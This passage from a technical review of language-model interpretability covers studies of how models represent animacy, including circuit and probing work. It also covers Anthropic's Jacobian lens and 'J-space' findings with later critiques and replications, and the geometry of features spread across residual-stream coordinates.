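Hanna and colleagues tested ten decoder models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, beginning with nouns used with their usual animacy. They took 2,000 sentence pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts. A model was correct if it gave the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability, such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" over "That book had cleaned a fork", or "Lisa was kissed by the boys" over "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". On active sentences, the models were correct more than 80% of the time, and some beat the human score of 87%. On passive sentences, they scored about 80%, compared with 86% for people.

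These errors are fairly easy to detect. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models do better when a noun breaks a verb's requirements than when an event is merely unlikely. A model could also pass such a test by learning which words tend to occur together, without treating animacy as a property of the thing described.

Hanna and colleagues therefore used stories in which objects behave like people. Earlier experiments had used these stories to measure the N400, a brain response that is stronger for words that don't fit their context. For the models, the researchers measured surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3.

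In one set of 60 stories, a nurse talks to either a sailor or an oar who has been in a boating accident. The models gave "oar" a very low probability at its first mention but a much higher one at its third and fifth. By the third mention, people's brain responses to the oar and the sailor no longer differed. Only the largest models matched this result, and most of the others still gave "oar" a significantly lower probability than "sailor".

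Copying could explain much of the drop, because a word that has occurred once is likely to occur again. Another set of stories avoids this problem by ending on a word that hasn't appeared earlier. After a story about a diamond who likes eating erasers and singing, the models gave "foolish" a higher probability than "valuable" as a description of the diamond. The larger models favored the word that fit the story in more than 90% of the stories. Without the story, the models gave "valuable" the higher probability.

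A final test used 10,000 short openings with only one cue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". The researchers compared the predicted next words with those after "The chair began to" and those after an opening about a person, such as "The woman began to". In every model, adding the cue moved the predictions towards those for a person. In the OPT models, and slightly in the LLaMA models, the predictions ended up closer to those for a person than to those for an ordinary object. The cue did not always work. After "The telephone sighed and began to", the most likely next word was still "ring".

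In a decoder, only the vectors from "spoke" onward could record that this chair is animate. The predictions don't show whether they do, because "spoke" might make "laugh" more likely whatever the subject is. Hanna and colleagues cite a simple model that predicts from the context and ignores the inanimate character, and they caution that behaviour alone can't reveal the mechanism.

### From the verb to the expected agent

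Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism in four decoder models, using pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the verb. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing, such as a light.

GPT-5.4 proposed nouns and verbs in ten subject areas, which combined to make 20,000 pairs. The researchers removed implausible pairs, and then those in which any model's tokenizer split the noun or the verb. This left 9,532 pairs for all four models.

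No single next word is correct, so they compared a list of nouns for people ("officer", "farmer") with a list of inanimate nouns. Each list had between 401 and 450 nouns, depending on the model. Their measure, the average logit difference, is:

D(x) = (1/|A|) Σ logit(a | x) − (1/|I|) Σ logit(i | x)

Here *x* is the unfinished sentence, A is the list of nouns for people and I is the list of inanimate nouns. The first sum runs over every noun *a* in A and the second over every noun *i* in I, and |A| and |I| are the numbers of nouns in each list. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token. D is positive if the nouns for people have higher logits on average and negative if the inanimate nouns do.

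A model succeeded on a pair only if D was positive for the "examined" sentence and negative for the "blinded" one. Random signs would meet this criterion for 25% of pairs, and the models met it for 45% to 50%. The criterion may understate the models' sensitivity to the verb, because a model with a constant bias towards people would fail whenever "blinded" lowered D but left it above zero.

The researchers then searched for a circuit, a set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can replace what one component contributes to another's input and leave the other contributions alone. Each such connection is an edge. Punzo and colleagues estimated every edge's effect on D from gradients, ranked the edges, and patched the highest-ranked ones: they ran the "blinded" sentence but gave those edges their values from the "examined"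 run. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two sentences that this restores:

faithfulness = (D after patching − D for "blinded") / (D for "examined" − D for "blinded")

If D is 2 for "examined", −1 for "blinded" and 1.55 after patching, faithfulness is 2.55/3, or 0.85. The researchers searched for circuits using 500 pairs that the model had clearly solved, then evaluated them on the other pairs it had solved. For each model, the table shows the smallest circuit they tried that reached an average faithfulness of 0.85. Accuracy is the share of the evaluation pairs that the circuit also gets right.

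| Model | Pairs solved by the full model | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49.5% | 1,342 | 0.86 | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% | 16,806 | 0.92 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.9% | 4,992 | 0.88 | 97% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 12,017 | 0.86 | 98% |

Qwen's circuit contains 1.74% of the model's edges, compared with 7% to 13% for the others, but it has more edges than the circuits in GPT-2 and Gemma. Punzo and colleagues call it much smaller, which is true only of its share of the model's edges. All four circuits are larger and more spread out than the circuits researchers have found for simpler tasks, such as deciding which of two numbers is greater.

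Randomly chosen edges restored almost none of the behaviour. The circuit's top 20 edges were also necessary. When the researchers gave them their "blinded" values during the "examined" run, faithfulness fell below 0.06 in every model. No other set of 20 edges they tried brought it below 0.58.

This core may not be specific to animacy, though, because each swap also replaces information about the verb's identity. An edge that carries this information into the model would matter for any prediction that depends on the verb.

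The connection from the embedding to the first MLP was among the most important. The first MLP ranked highest by a wide margin in GPT-2 and a narrow one in Llama, and tied with a later MLP for highest in Gemma and Qwen. It had little direct effect on the final preference for people or things, which came mostly from later MLPs. The first MLP therefore seems to prepare information for later layers, as it does for plural nouns in Pythia-70M.

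The model makes its prediction at the final "the", so attention has to bring information there from the verb. In Llama, early heads at "by" attend to the verb, and a much later head at "the" attends to "by", which suggests that the information passes through "by". The route is less clear in the other models. The heads attend to nearly the same positions in both sentences, so the difference must lie mainly in the vectors they read.

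### What the earliest vectors separate

Punzo and colleagues also examined the verb's vector before any layer had changed it. They used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. On a plot of the top two directions, verbs like "examined" and verbs like "blinded" formed separate groups in all four models.

This result shows that the embeddings already distinguish verbs that tend to have a person as agent from verbs that often have a thing or a force. It doesn't show that they mark nouns like "dog" as animate and nouns like "ball" as inanimate, because the sentence has no agent yet and its only noun, "victim", is the same in both versions.

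Even for the verbs, animacy is only one possible explanation. The researchers' examples of verbs that usually go with people include "audited", "translated" and "designed", and their examples of verbs that usually go with things include "crushed", "flooded" and "shattered". A direction that separated skilled work from damage would split these verbs in much the same way.

### The circuits transfer unevenly

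Punzo and colleagues tested the same circuits on three related tasks. The first used BLiMP sentences, such as "Amanda was respected by some", with the original lists of nouns. The second kept the sentences but replaced the nouns with names, either of people or of places, organisations, products or works. The third changed both the sentences and the nouns. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets.

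| Model | BLiMP sentences, nouns | Original sentences, names | BLiMP sentences, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The full models score 100% in the middle column because the researchers kept only the pairs that each model had solved. The BLiMP results are harder to interpret because all of the sentences require an animate agent, so a circuit that always favored people would score 100% without responding to the verb. GPT-2's fall from 95% to 5% could mean that changing the word lists made the circuit go from generally favoring people to generally favoring things.

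The middle column is better evidence of transfer, because each pair has one sentence that calls for a person and one that calls for a thing. On these pairs, the circuits keep much of their accuracy but lose some faithfulness, which drops to 0.53 in GPT-2. The researchers also searched for new circuits using the names. When they compared old and new edge sets of equal size, 39% to 68% of all the edges in either set were in both. They conclude that each model has a circuit for this behaviour, but not one general animacy circuit. Their list of animate nouns named only people, so the results may not extend to animals.

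### Reading animacy from the noun

In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network on artificial sentences and found that its vectors for animate and inanimate nouns formed separate clusters. Later results for word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context, were mixed. Punzo and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found animacy hard to recover from such embeddings, while *Living Machines* (2020) describes an animacy classifier for Dutch folk tales that came close to the best possible score using word embeddings alone.

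Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, probed for animacy directly, using five-word sentences such as "The turtle betrayed the judge" and "The car betrayed the judge". They trained a separate non-linear probe on the last-layer vectors at each position. In OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, the probes could read the subject's animacy almost perfectly at every word after the subject, but noticeably less well at the subject itself. One possible reason is that by the last layer, the vector at "turtle" mainly helps predict the next word.

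The probes could not have relied on clues in the other words, because word embeddings for those words gave chance accuracy. Memorising the nouns is also unlikely to explain the near-perfect scores for animacy, even though each task used only 100 nouns, because probes that had to pick out the subject from 30 possible nouns were well below 100% accurate.

The weak result at the noun may not hold for newer models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) covers Llama-type models, including versions altered so that tokens can attend to later words. Its last-layer probes for subject and object animacy mostly scored above 0.9, and about 1.0 at the subject noun.

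Both studies report results from the end of the model, so they don't show where animacy first becomes readable. The closest layer-by-layer evidence covers word meaning more broadly. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) examined Llama 3.2 3B with two-word texts such as "An apple". Averaged over twenty properties of objects, probe accuracy peaked at layers 2 to 7, declined, then rose again near the output. *Where meaning lives* (2026) covers 58 psychological properties of words in ten models. These properties were rarely most readable in the last layer, and the best layer depended on whether the word appeared in context or by itself. Noun animacy may well be most readable in the early layers too, but an average over many properties can't establish that.

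A high probe score doesn't mean that a model represents animacy as people do. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) lists animacy, along with emotion and socialness, among the dimensions on which models differ most from patterns in human brain activity.

### Choosing between active and passive

Animacy also affects whether people use the active or the passive. English speakers tend to use the passive to describe a person, as in "the man who's being punched by the woman", but are more willing to use the active for a thing, as in "the sandbag that the woman is punching". Li, Cong and Francis (2025) measured this preference in *Beyond Binary Animacy* by asking five native speakers to describe pictures. They also counted such relative clauses in a sample of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. The table shows how often each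 group of clauses was passive.

| Noun described | Agent | Speakers | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | Animate | 96% | 20% |
| Inanimate | Animate | 63% | 20% |
| Animate | Inanimate | 95% | 50% |
| Inanimate | Inanimate | 82% | 52% |

The researchers then compared the probabilities that several models assigned to the active and passive versions of 384 sentences. DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, matched the speakers' pattern most closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across the four conditions. GPT-Neo assigned higher probabilities to active sentences overall and had a correlation of −0.66. BERT-base assigned the passive a higher probability so often that animacy had no significant effect.

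Li and colleagues argue that the training text alone can't explain DistilGPT-2's human-like pattern. The web sample is too small to settle this. Judging by its percentages, it had about 107 clauses, only five of which had two animate nouns.

Punzo and colleagues report that in 2026 the same three researchers identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that mediate animacy's effect on the choice between active and passive. This finding bears more directly on noun animacy than the circuit study does, because a model choosing between "the man who's being punched" and "the man that the woman is punching" has to use the animacy of a noun it has already processed. To continue "The victim was examined by the", it only has to predict what kind of noun comes next.

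## Abstract content in the middle layers

Part of speech, grammatical role and animacy all describe a word or its place in a sentence. A vector can also hold information about how the meanings of several words fit together, such as the connection between organs and churches.

### Word meanings, relations and analogies

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan probed the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B for relations and analogies as well as the properties of single objects.

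| What the probe had to predict | Example | Layers where accuracy peaked |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one object | "An apple" (is it edible?) | 2–7 |
| A relation between two things | "A church and organ" (are they related?) | 8–12 |
| Whether an analogy is valid | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

Two of the tests made shortcuts difficult. In one, the probe had to predict whether an animal would eat a certain food. Bogdan trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse. This flipped the right answer for every food, so memorising the foods could not help. In the other, the invalid analogies reversed only the last pair, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both pairs still name related things, so the probe had to detect that the relations run in opposite directions. The results show a clear step from single objects to relations,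 but the step from relations to analogies is less clear because the two peaks overlap.

Later layers can hold simple content as well as more abstract content. Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after each text and recorded the vector at the last word. Probes could still predict facts about the opening sentence well above chance, and their accuracy peaked in deeper layers than without the filler. A late layer may therefore encode something as simple as whether an object mentioned 100 words earlier was edible.

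Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, departs further from an orderly rise in abstraction. The readability of relations and analogies peaked around layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33. The double peak is clearest in what the attention and MLP parts add to the stream. Facts from before the filler were most readable near the second peak, so Bogdan speculates that the model may relate neighbouring words first and then revise the result using the wider context. Bogdan also suggests that there might be two separate hierarchies. The double peak may not be due to the model's size, since the 70B model had also been through instruction tuning (further training to follow requests).

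In the second half of the 70B model, the attention outputs of successive layers alternated between carrying these relations strongly and weakly. The same layers tended to be strong across experiments. A study that sampled attention output only every few layers could easily get a misleading profile.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have to choose a probe's property in advance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with the Jacobian lens, the method behind the ranked word lists mentioned earlier. It works in four steps:

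1. Run a text through the model and take the vector *h* for one token at the chosen layer.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of *h* would change each coordinate of the last layer's vector, at the same token and at every later one. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, each result is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average these matrices over tokens and over 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
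4. To read a new vector from that layer, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output step, as if the product were the last layer's vector.

In symbols:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all texts, all tokens t and all tokens t′ ≥ t

word scores = softmax(W · Norm(J h))

W is the model's output matrix, with one row for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output step to *h* directly. It works well in the model's last layers and less well in earlier ones.

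The averaging in step 3 determines what the lens can find. Suppose that a small push along direction A or direction B changes the score for "spider" as follows in three texts (the numbers are invented):

| Direction | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| B | +3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Direction B has the larger effect in every text, but its effects cancel out when averaged. Only direction A's effect remains, because it makes the model more likely to output "spider" whatever the context.

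The lens also gives each vocabulary entry its own direction at every layer. This direction, called the entry's lens vector, is the entry's row in the matrix product WJ. The larger an activation vector's projection on the lens vector for "spider", the higher "spider" tends to rank.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high on the list in its intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's components along "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions, which is good evidence that the model uses these directions.

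The list can also change from layer to layer as a calculation proceeds. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" in Claude Opus 4.5, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

In Sonnet 4.5, the lists are noisy in the early layers, contain relevant concepts from about 38% of the way through the layers, and shift to the next word at about 92%. Between these points, a concept tends to stay near the top of the lists over several neighbouring tokens.

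### The J-space and its capacity

A list ranks every word in the vocabulary, so it does not show how many of them the vector really contains. To count them, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each vector as a sum of a few lens vectors:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

They call the set of all such sums the J-space, usually with *k* no higher than 25. The limit on *k* is essential because a model like Llama 3.1 8B would have about 128,000 lens vectors for 4,096 coordinates, and with enough terms they could rebuild almost any vector. With so many to choose from, even a few lens vectors will partly fit a vector by chance, so the researchers compared the lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions.

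Lens vectors were added until one more improved the fit by less than a random direction would. Almost no lens vectors passed this test in the first third of the model, but a median of about 25 passed in the middle band. Together, those 25 never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the random directions did.

The lens's top 25 words may represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several of them may describe one object or scene, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An experiment with lists supports this. As Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the lens's top 25 at each comma included only about six of the words read so far, even counting words that appeared at any layer of the middle band. At a single layer, the number was one or two. When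 the list contained 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including those the model had not yet read. The model was presumably representing the category, which the lens can show only as many separate animal names.

### Removing the J-space content

To find out what this content is for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors from every token's vector across a range of layers. They kept any lens vector whose word was among the model's ten most likely next words, so that the removal would affect the model's intermediate steps more than its answer.

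Sonnet 4.5 could judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable about as well as before, even when the removal covered the widest range of layers. Its scores on sentiment, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage also barely changed. But its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores on translation, summarising and completing analogies dropped well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

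Sparing the likely next words may have helped the model on tasks with only a few possible answers, because those answers were probably all among the spared words. A comparison on maths problems partly avoids this problem. The removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered the same problems directly. This fits the view that the J-space holds intermediate results, which the model no longer needs to hold there once it has written them out.

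A model can also use grammatical information without the name for it appearing in the lens. In one test, a passage called for an adjective next, and the model predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words anywhere in the passage. When the model had to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared among them at three positions.

The researchers also built a probe for tense and removed the probe's J-space component. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. When they told the model to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, "past" rose in the lens's list, but the probe's reading barely changed.

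### Blending two countries

Most of the evidence that something changes about a third of the way through the model comes from the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment whose main measurement does not use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embedding rows:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

With α = 0, the model receives country B, and with α = 1, country A. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting vector lay along the line from the pure-B vector to the pure-A vector:

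share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer passed the blend along unchanged, an α of 0.4 would give a share of about 0.4. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the early layers did roughly this. But from about 38% of the way through the model, the share was close to either 0 or 1, and switched between them at a threshold value of α.

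An average of 0.5 at the threshold could mean that every vector is halfway between the two countries, or that half of the vectors are near each one. In the early layers, the individual vectors were near the halfway point. By the middle of the band, they clustered near one country or the other, so the same blend gave one country in some sentences and the other in the rest.

The change was spread over several layers. The range of α over which the share rose from 10% to 90% narrowed steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth, slightly earlier for the part of the vector along the two countries' lens vectors than for the part outside the J-space. The experiment is good evidence that the vector comes to represent one country rather than a mixture at about the depth where the lens becomes informative. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, because there a model never receives a mix of two countries'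 embeddings.

### What the rest of the vector holds

Because the J-space accounts for so little of the variance, most of a middle-layer vector must encode something else. Gurnee and colleagues examined this remainder with a sparse autoencoder, checking whether each latent's direction pointed mainly towards a few lens vectors. After they excluded latents that mostly promote the next word, the share that met this criterion peaked at about 15%.

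The latents that aligned least with the lens mostly tracked syntax and structural details of the text. One responded to the loop variable in a piece of code, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and another to section headings in academic papers. A latent that aligned with the lens responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages.

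Other results in the paper suggest that much of the variance outside the J-space concerns the same concepts as the J-space, so these counts do not show that syntax makes up 90% of the variance. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers asked the model about it, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of the variance in such a vector lay in the J-space, although the subtraction should have removed most of what the prompts had in common.

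The J-space part, though small, had most of the effect on what the model said. After the model was told to think of an item such as a sport, swapping the J-space parts of two concept vectors put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining parts, scaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials.

Some of the remainder may be concepts that have no token of their own. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, prompted Llama 3.1 8B for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first infer "black hole". At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth but could not list "black hole" because the phrase is not in the vocabulary.

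The lens's own mathematics also helps to explain why it finds so little syntax. According to Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, its response to a direction *v* of length one is a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, *a*, is the average size of the effect that a push along *v* has on the last layer. The other two, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the effect is across later tokens (ρ_τ) and across texts (ρ_c). Direction B in the example above scores zero because its effects cancel across texts.

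Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of something that stays steady from token to token, and word type as an example of something that changes quickly. The lens would therefore tend to miss part of speech even if it strongly affected the output, so the scarcity of syntax in the J-space is partly a result of how the lens works. They also prove that a direction the lens favours can account for any share of the variance, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how important the content is.

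### Early layers and other models

Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot tell why the lens gives poor results in the first third of a model. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form that the lens cannot read, since J has to stand in for all the later layers.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found evidence for the second explanation in Qwen3-8B, which has a width of 4,096. They studied two sources of error. The first is that the later layers are not linear, so no single matrix can reproduce them exactly. The second is that averaging the Jacobians is guaranteed to give the best matrix only if the activations are normally distributed, which they are not. Both errors were larger in layers further from the output.

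Bogdan's probes also suggest that the early layers hold some word meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes read the meanings of single words best in the first quarter of the layers. Even in Sonnet 4.5, the names of unblended countries began to appear in the lens after only a few layers. It is still unknown whether the early layers also hold conclusions that the text doesn't state, such as "spider".

Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, assessed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), and repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Nanda accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in directions the lens can find, and reports that the core findings held up. The layers divided less cleanly, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle instead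 of one.

The two-step questions gave a more ambiguous result in Qwen, where swapping the lens vectors of the final answers worked better than swapping those of the intermediate concepts. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, swapping "France" could change the answer just because it also swaps part of "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the country first. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. The arithmetic result did not replicate, possibly because of experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities.

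The Jacobian lens did badly in much smaller models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) compared it with the logit lens on predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Next-token prediction is not a fair test of the lens's main purpose. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was also worse at this task, but it was better at finding intermediate concepts. In GPT-2, however, it was also worse at predicting the next several tokens, even though its matrix takes later tokens into account.

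## Why one concept is spread over many coordinates

Probes, steering vectors and lens vectors all assign a weight to every coordinate of the residual stream. Geometry explains this if a feature's direction has no special relation to the axes. In a model 4,096 wide, any one coordinate then holds only about 1/64 of the feature's strength, and the contributions of other features obscure it.

### One sixty-fourth

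If a direction of length one is chosen at random, with every direction equally likely, its 4,096 squared coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096. The typical size of a coordinate is the square root of that, 1/64, or about 0.016.

Two random directions also have a cosine of typical size 1/64. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along coordinate 1, all angles stay the same, and the cosine equals the second direction's first coordinate. A cosine of 1/64 corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees, and about 99.7% of random pairs are between 87.3 and 92.7 degrees apart.

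### Reading one feature among 200

Suppose 200 features (an illustrative number) are active at a token, each with strength 1 and its own random direction. The activation vector is the sum of these 200 directions, one of which is the direction for "plural".

In a single coordinate, "plural" contributes about 1/64. Each of the other 199 features also contributes about 1/64, with a random sign. Numbers with random signs mostly cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of how many there are:

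- signal: 1/64 ≈ 0.016
- interference: √199 × 1/64 ≈ 0.22
- ratio: 1/√199 ≈ 0.07

Now project the vector onto the direction for "plural". That direction has length one, so "plural" contributes 1. Each other feature contributes its cosine with "plural", again about 1/64 with a random sign:

- signal: 1
- interference: √199 × 1/64 ≈ 0.22
- ratio: 64/√199 ≈ 4.5

Projecting onto the "plural" direction gives a signal 64 times as large as reading one coordinate, with the same interference. The projection multiplies each coordinate by the weight that "plural" has there, then adds the products. For "plural" itself, each product contains the square of the weight, which is never negative, so the 4,096 contributions all add up. For the other features, the products still have random signs and mostly cancel. Compared with a single product, the sum has 4,096 times the signal but only √4,096 = 64 times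 the interference, so the ratio of signal to interference is 64 times as high.

The gain is always the square root of the width, so it is about 23 in Pythia-70M and 85 in Kimi K3. The number of active features affects both ratios equally:

| Active features | Ratio in one coordinate | Ratio on the feature's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 1.4 |

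If "plural" were active half the time, the best cut-off on a typical coordinate would classify about 51% of cases correctly, and the best cut-off on the projection about 99%. Choosing the best coordinate would raise the 51% only to about 55%, because the largest of 4,096 random weights is only about four times the typical one.

### How many directions fit

At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly so. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) defines two vectors as ε-almost orthogonal if their cosine lies between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, the number of random directions that fit can be estimated in four steps:

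1. Cosines between random directions roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/64, so 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero.
2. The chance that a given pair exceeds this, in either direction, is about 1.5 in 10 billion.
3. Among 100,000 directions there are about 5 billion pairs.
4. The expected number of pairs over the limit is therefore about 0.75, which leaves roughly an even chance that there are none.

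So about 100,000 random directions fit, or 24 per coordinate, if we draw them independently and keep every one. At that point the first clash becomes likely, but the space is still far from full. If we redrew each new direction that clashed with an earlier one, only about one draw in seven would clash even with a billion directions already in place.

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) made a similar estimate for Llama 2 7B, which is also 4,096 wide, with a stricter limit of 0.0645. A formula fitted to the best of 1,000 random draws gives only 277 directions, while one fitted to directions that a computer had pushed apart gives about 40 million. The larger figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used at most 32,000 vectors. Guha's simpler formula for the same data would give about 2 billion, and Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable.

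Llama 2's embedding rows overlap more than random rows would. The mean cosine between its rows plus two standard deviations is 0.0645, compared with about 0.031 for random rows. Guha uses 0.0645 as the limit on overlap, but some pairs of rows exceed it by construction. The fact that Llama 2 has 32,000 rows and not 277 therefore doesn't support Guha's further claim that training must pack directions better than chance.

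Limiting the cosine between each pair of features also does little to limit the total interference. If 199 features all had a cosine of +0.1 with "plural", they would add 19.9 to a signal of 1. The signal stays readable because some cosines are positive and others negative, so their contributions partly cancel.

Nor can careful arrangement reduce the average overlap by much. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower bound for *n* directions of length one in *d* dimensions:

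average squared cosine ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

For 100,000 directions and a width of 4,096, the lowest possible average squared cosine between directions is 96% of the value for random directions. Arranging the directions well can remove the worst pairs, but it barely changes the typical interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the average squared cosine between rows of language models' output matrices is roughly 1 divided by the width, as it would be for random directions. Those rows represent vocabulary entries, though, and features inside the model may be arranged differently.

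### The first reason: rotation

These calculations assume that feature directions have nothing to do with the axes. One reason to expect this is the equivalence mentioned earlier, that a model with a rotated stream can behave exactly like the original. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove it for models with Llama's kind of normalisation. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ = I, and write activation vectors as rows:

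1. Multiply the embedding table by Q. Every token now starts with the vector xQ instead of x.
2. Multiply every matrix W that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on its left. The result is xQQᵀW = xW, so each neuron and attention head receives exactly the same input as before.
3. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on its right. Each addition is now rotated in the same way as the vector it joins.
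4. Multiply the output matrix by Qᵀ on its left, which undoes the rotation before the model scores the next token.

The same Q has to be used everywhere, as *ARO* (2026) stresses, because all the layers add to one stream.

Rotating two coordinates by 45 degrees shows how one concept spreads over both. Suppose coordinate 1 is 1 for animate nouns and coordinate 2 is 1 for plural nouns.

| Word | Original vector | Rotated vector |
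|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| balls | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| dogs | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

A neuron that detected animacy with the weights (1, 0) now has the weights (0.71, 0.71), and it still gets 1 for "dog", 0 for "balls" and 1 for "dogs". But the first coordinate for "dogs" is 0 even though the word is both animate and plural.

This rotation works because no step applies a non-linear function to the stream's coordinates one at a time, as the MLP does to its neurons. Rotating first would change the result of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows that such functions force the individual units of two networks to match if linear maps relate the networks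 exactly at two neighbouring layers and the task makes real use of each unit's non-linearity.

Normalisation complicates the rotation argument. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect division by the root mean square. But the learned weight for each coordinate depends on the axes, so Ashkboos and colleagues first merge those weights into the matrices applied to the result. Older models such as OPT use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, the one with equal weights on all coordinates. Because the subtraction is linear, it can also be merged into the neighbouring matrices.

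After these adjustments the equivalence is exact. During training, however, the separate weights exist and let the model treat some coordinates differently from others.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the argument on a model with 200 million parameters and a single normalisation weight shared by all coordinates. When they rotated every matrix at random, the loss changed much less than it does between training runs with different random starting points. Engineers also rely on the equivalence. Ashkboos and colleagues use rotations to find coordinates they can delete, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses them to prepare models for storage in 4-bit numbers.

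Any model with one feature per axis has infinitely many equivalents in which the features are mixed across axes, and almost any rotation produces one. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, each coordinate will carry about 1/64 of each feature's strength. But the equivalence doesn't prove this assumption, and the axes of real models do differ from random ones.

### The second reason: superposition

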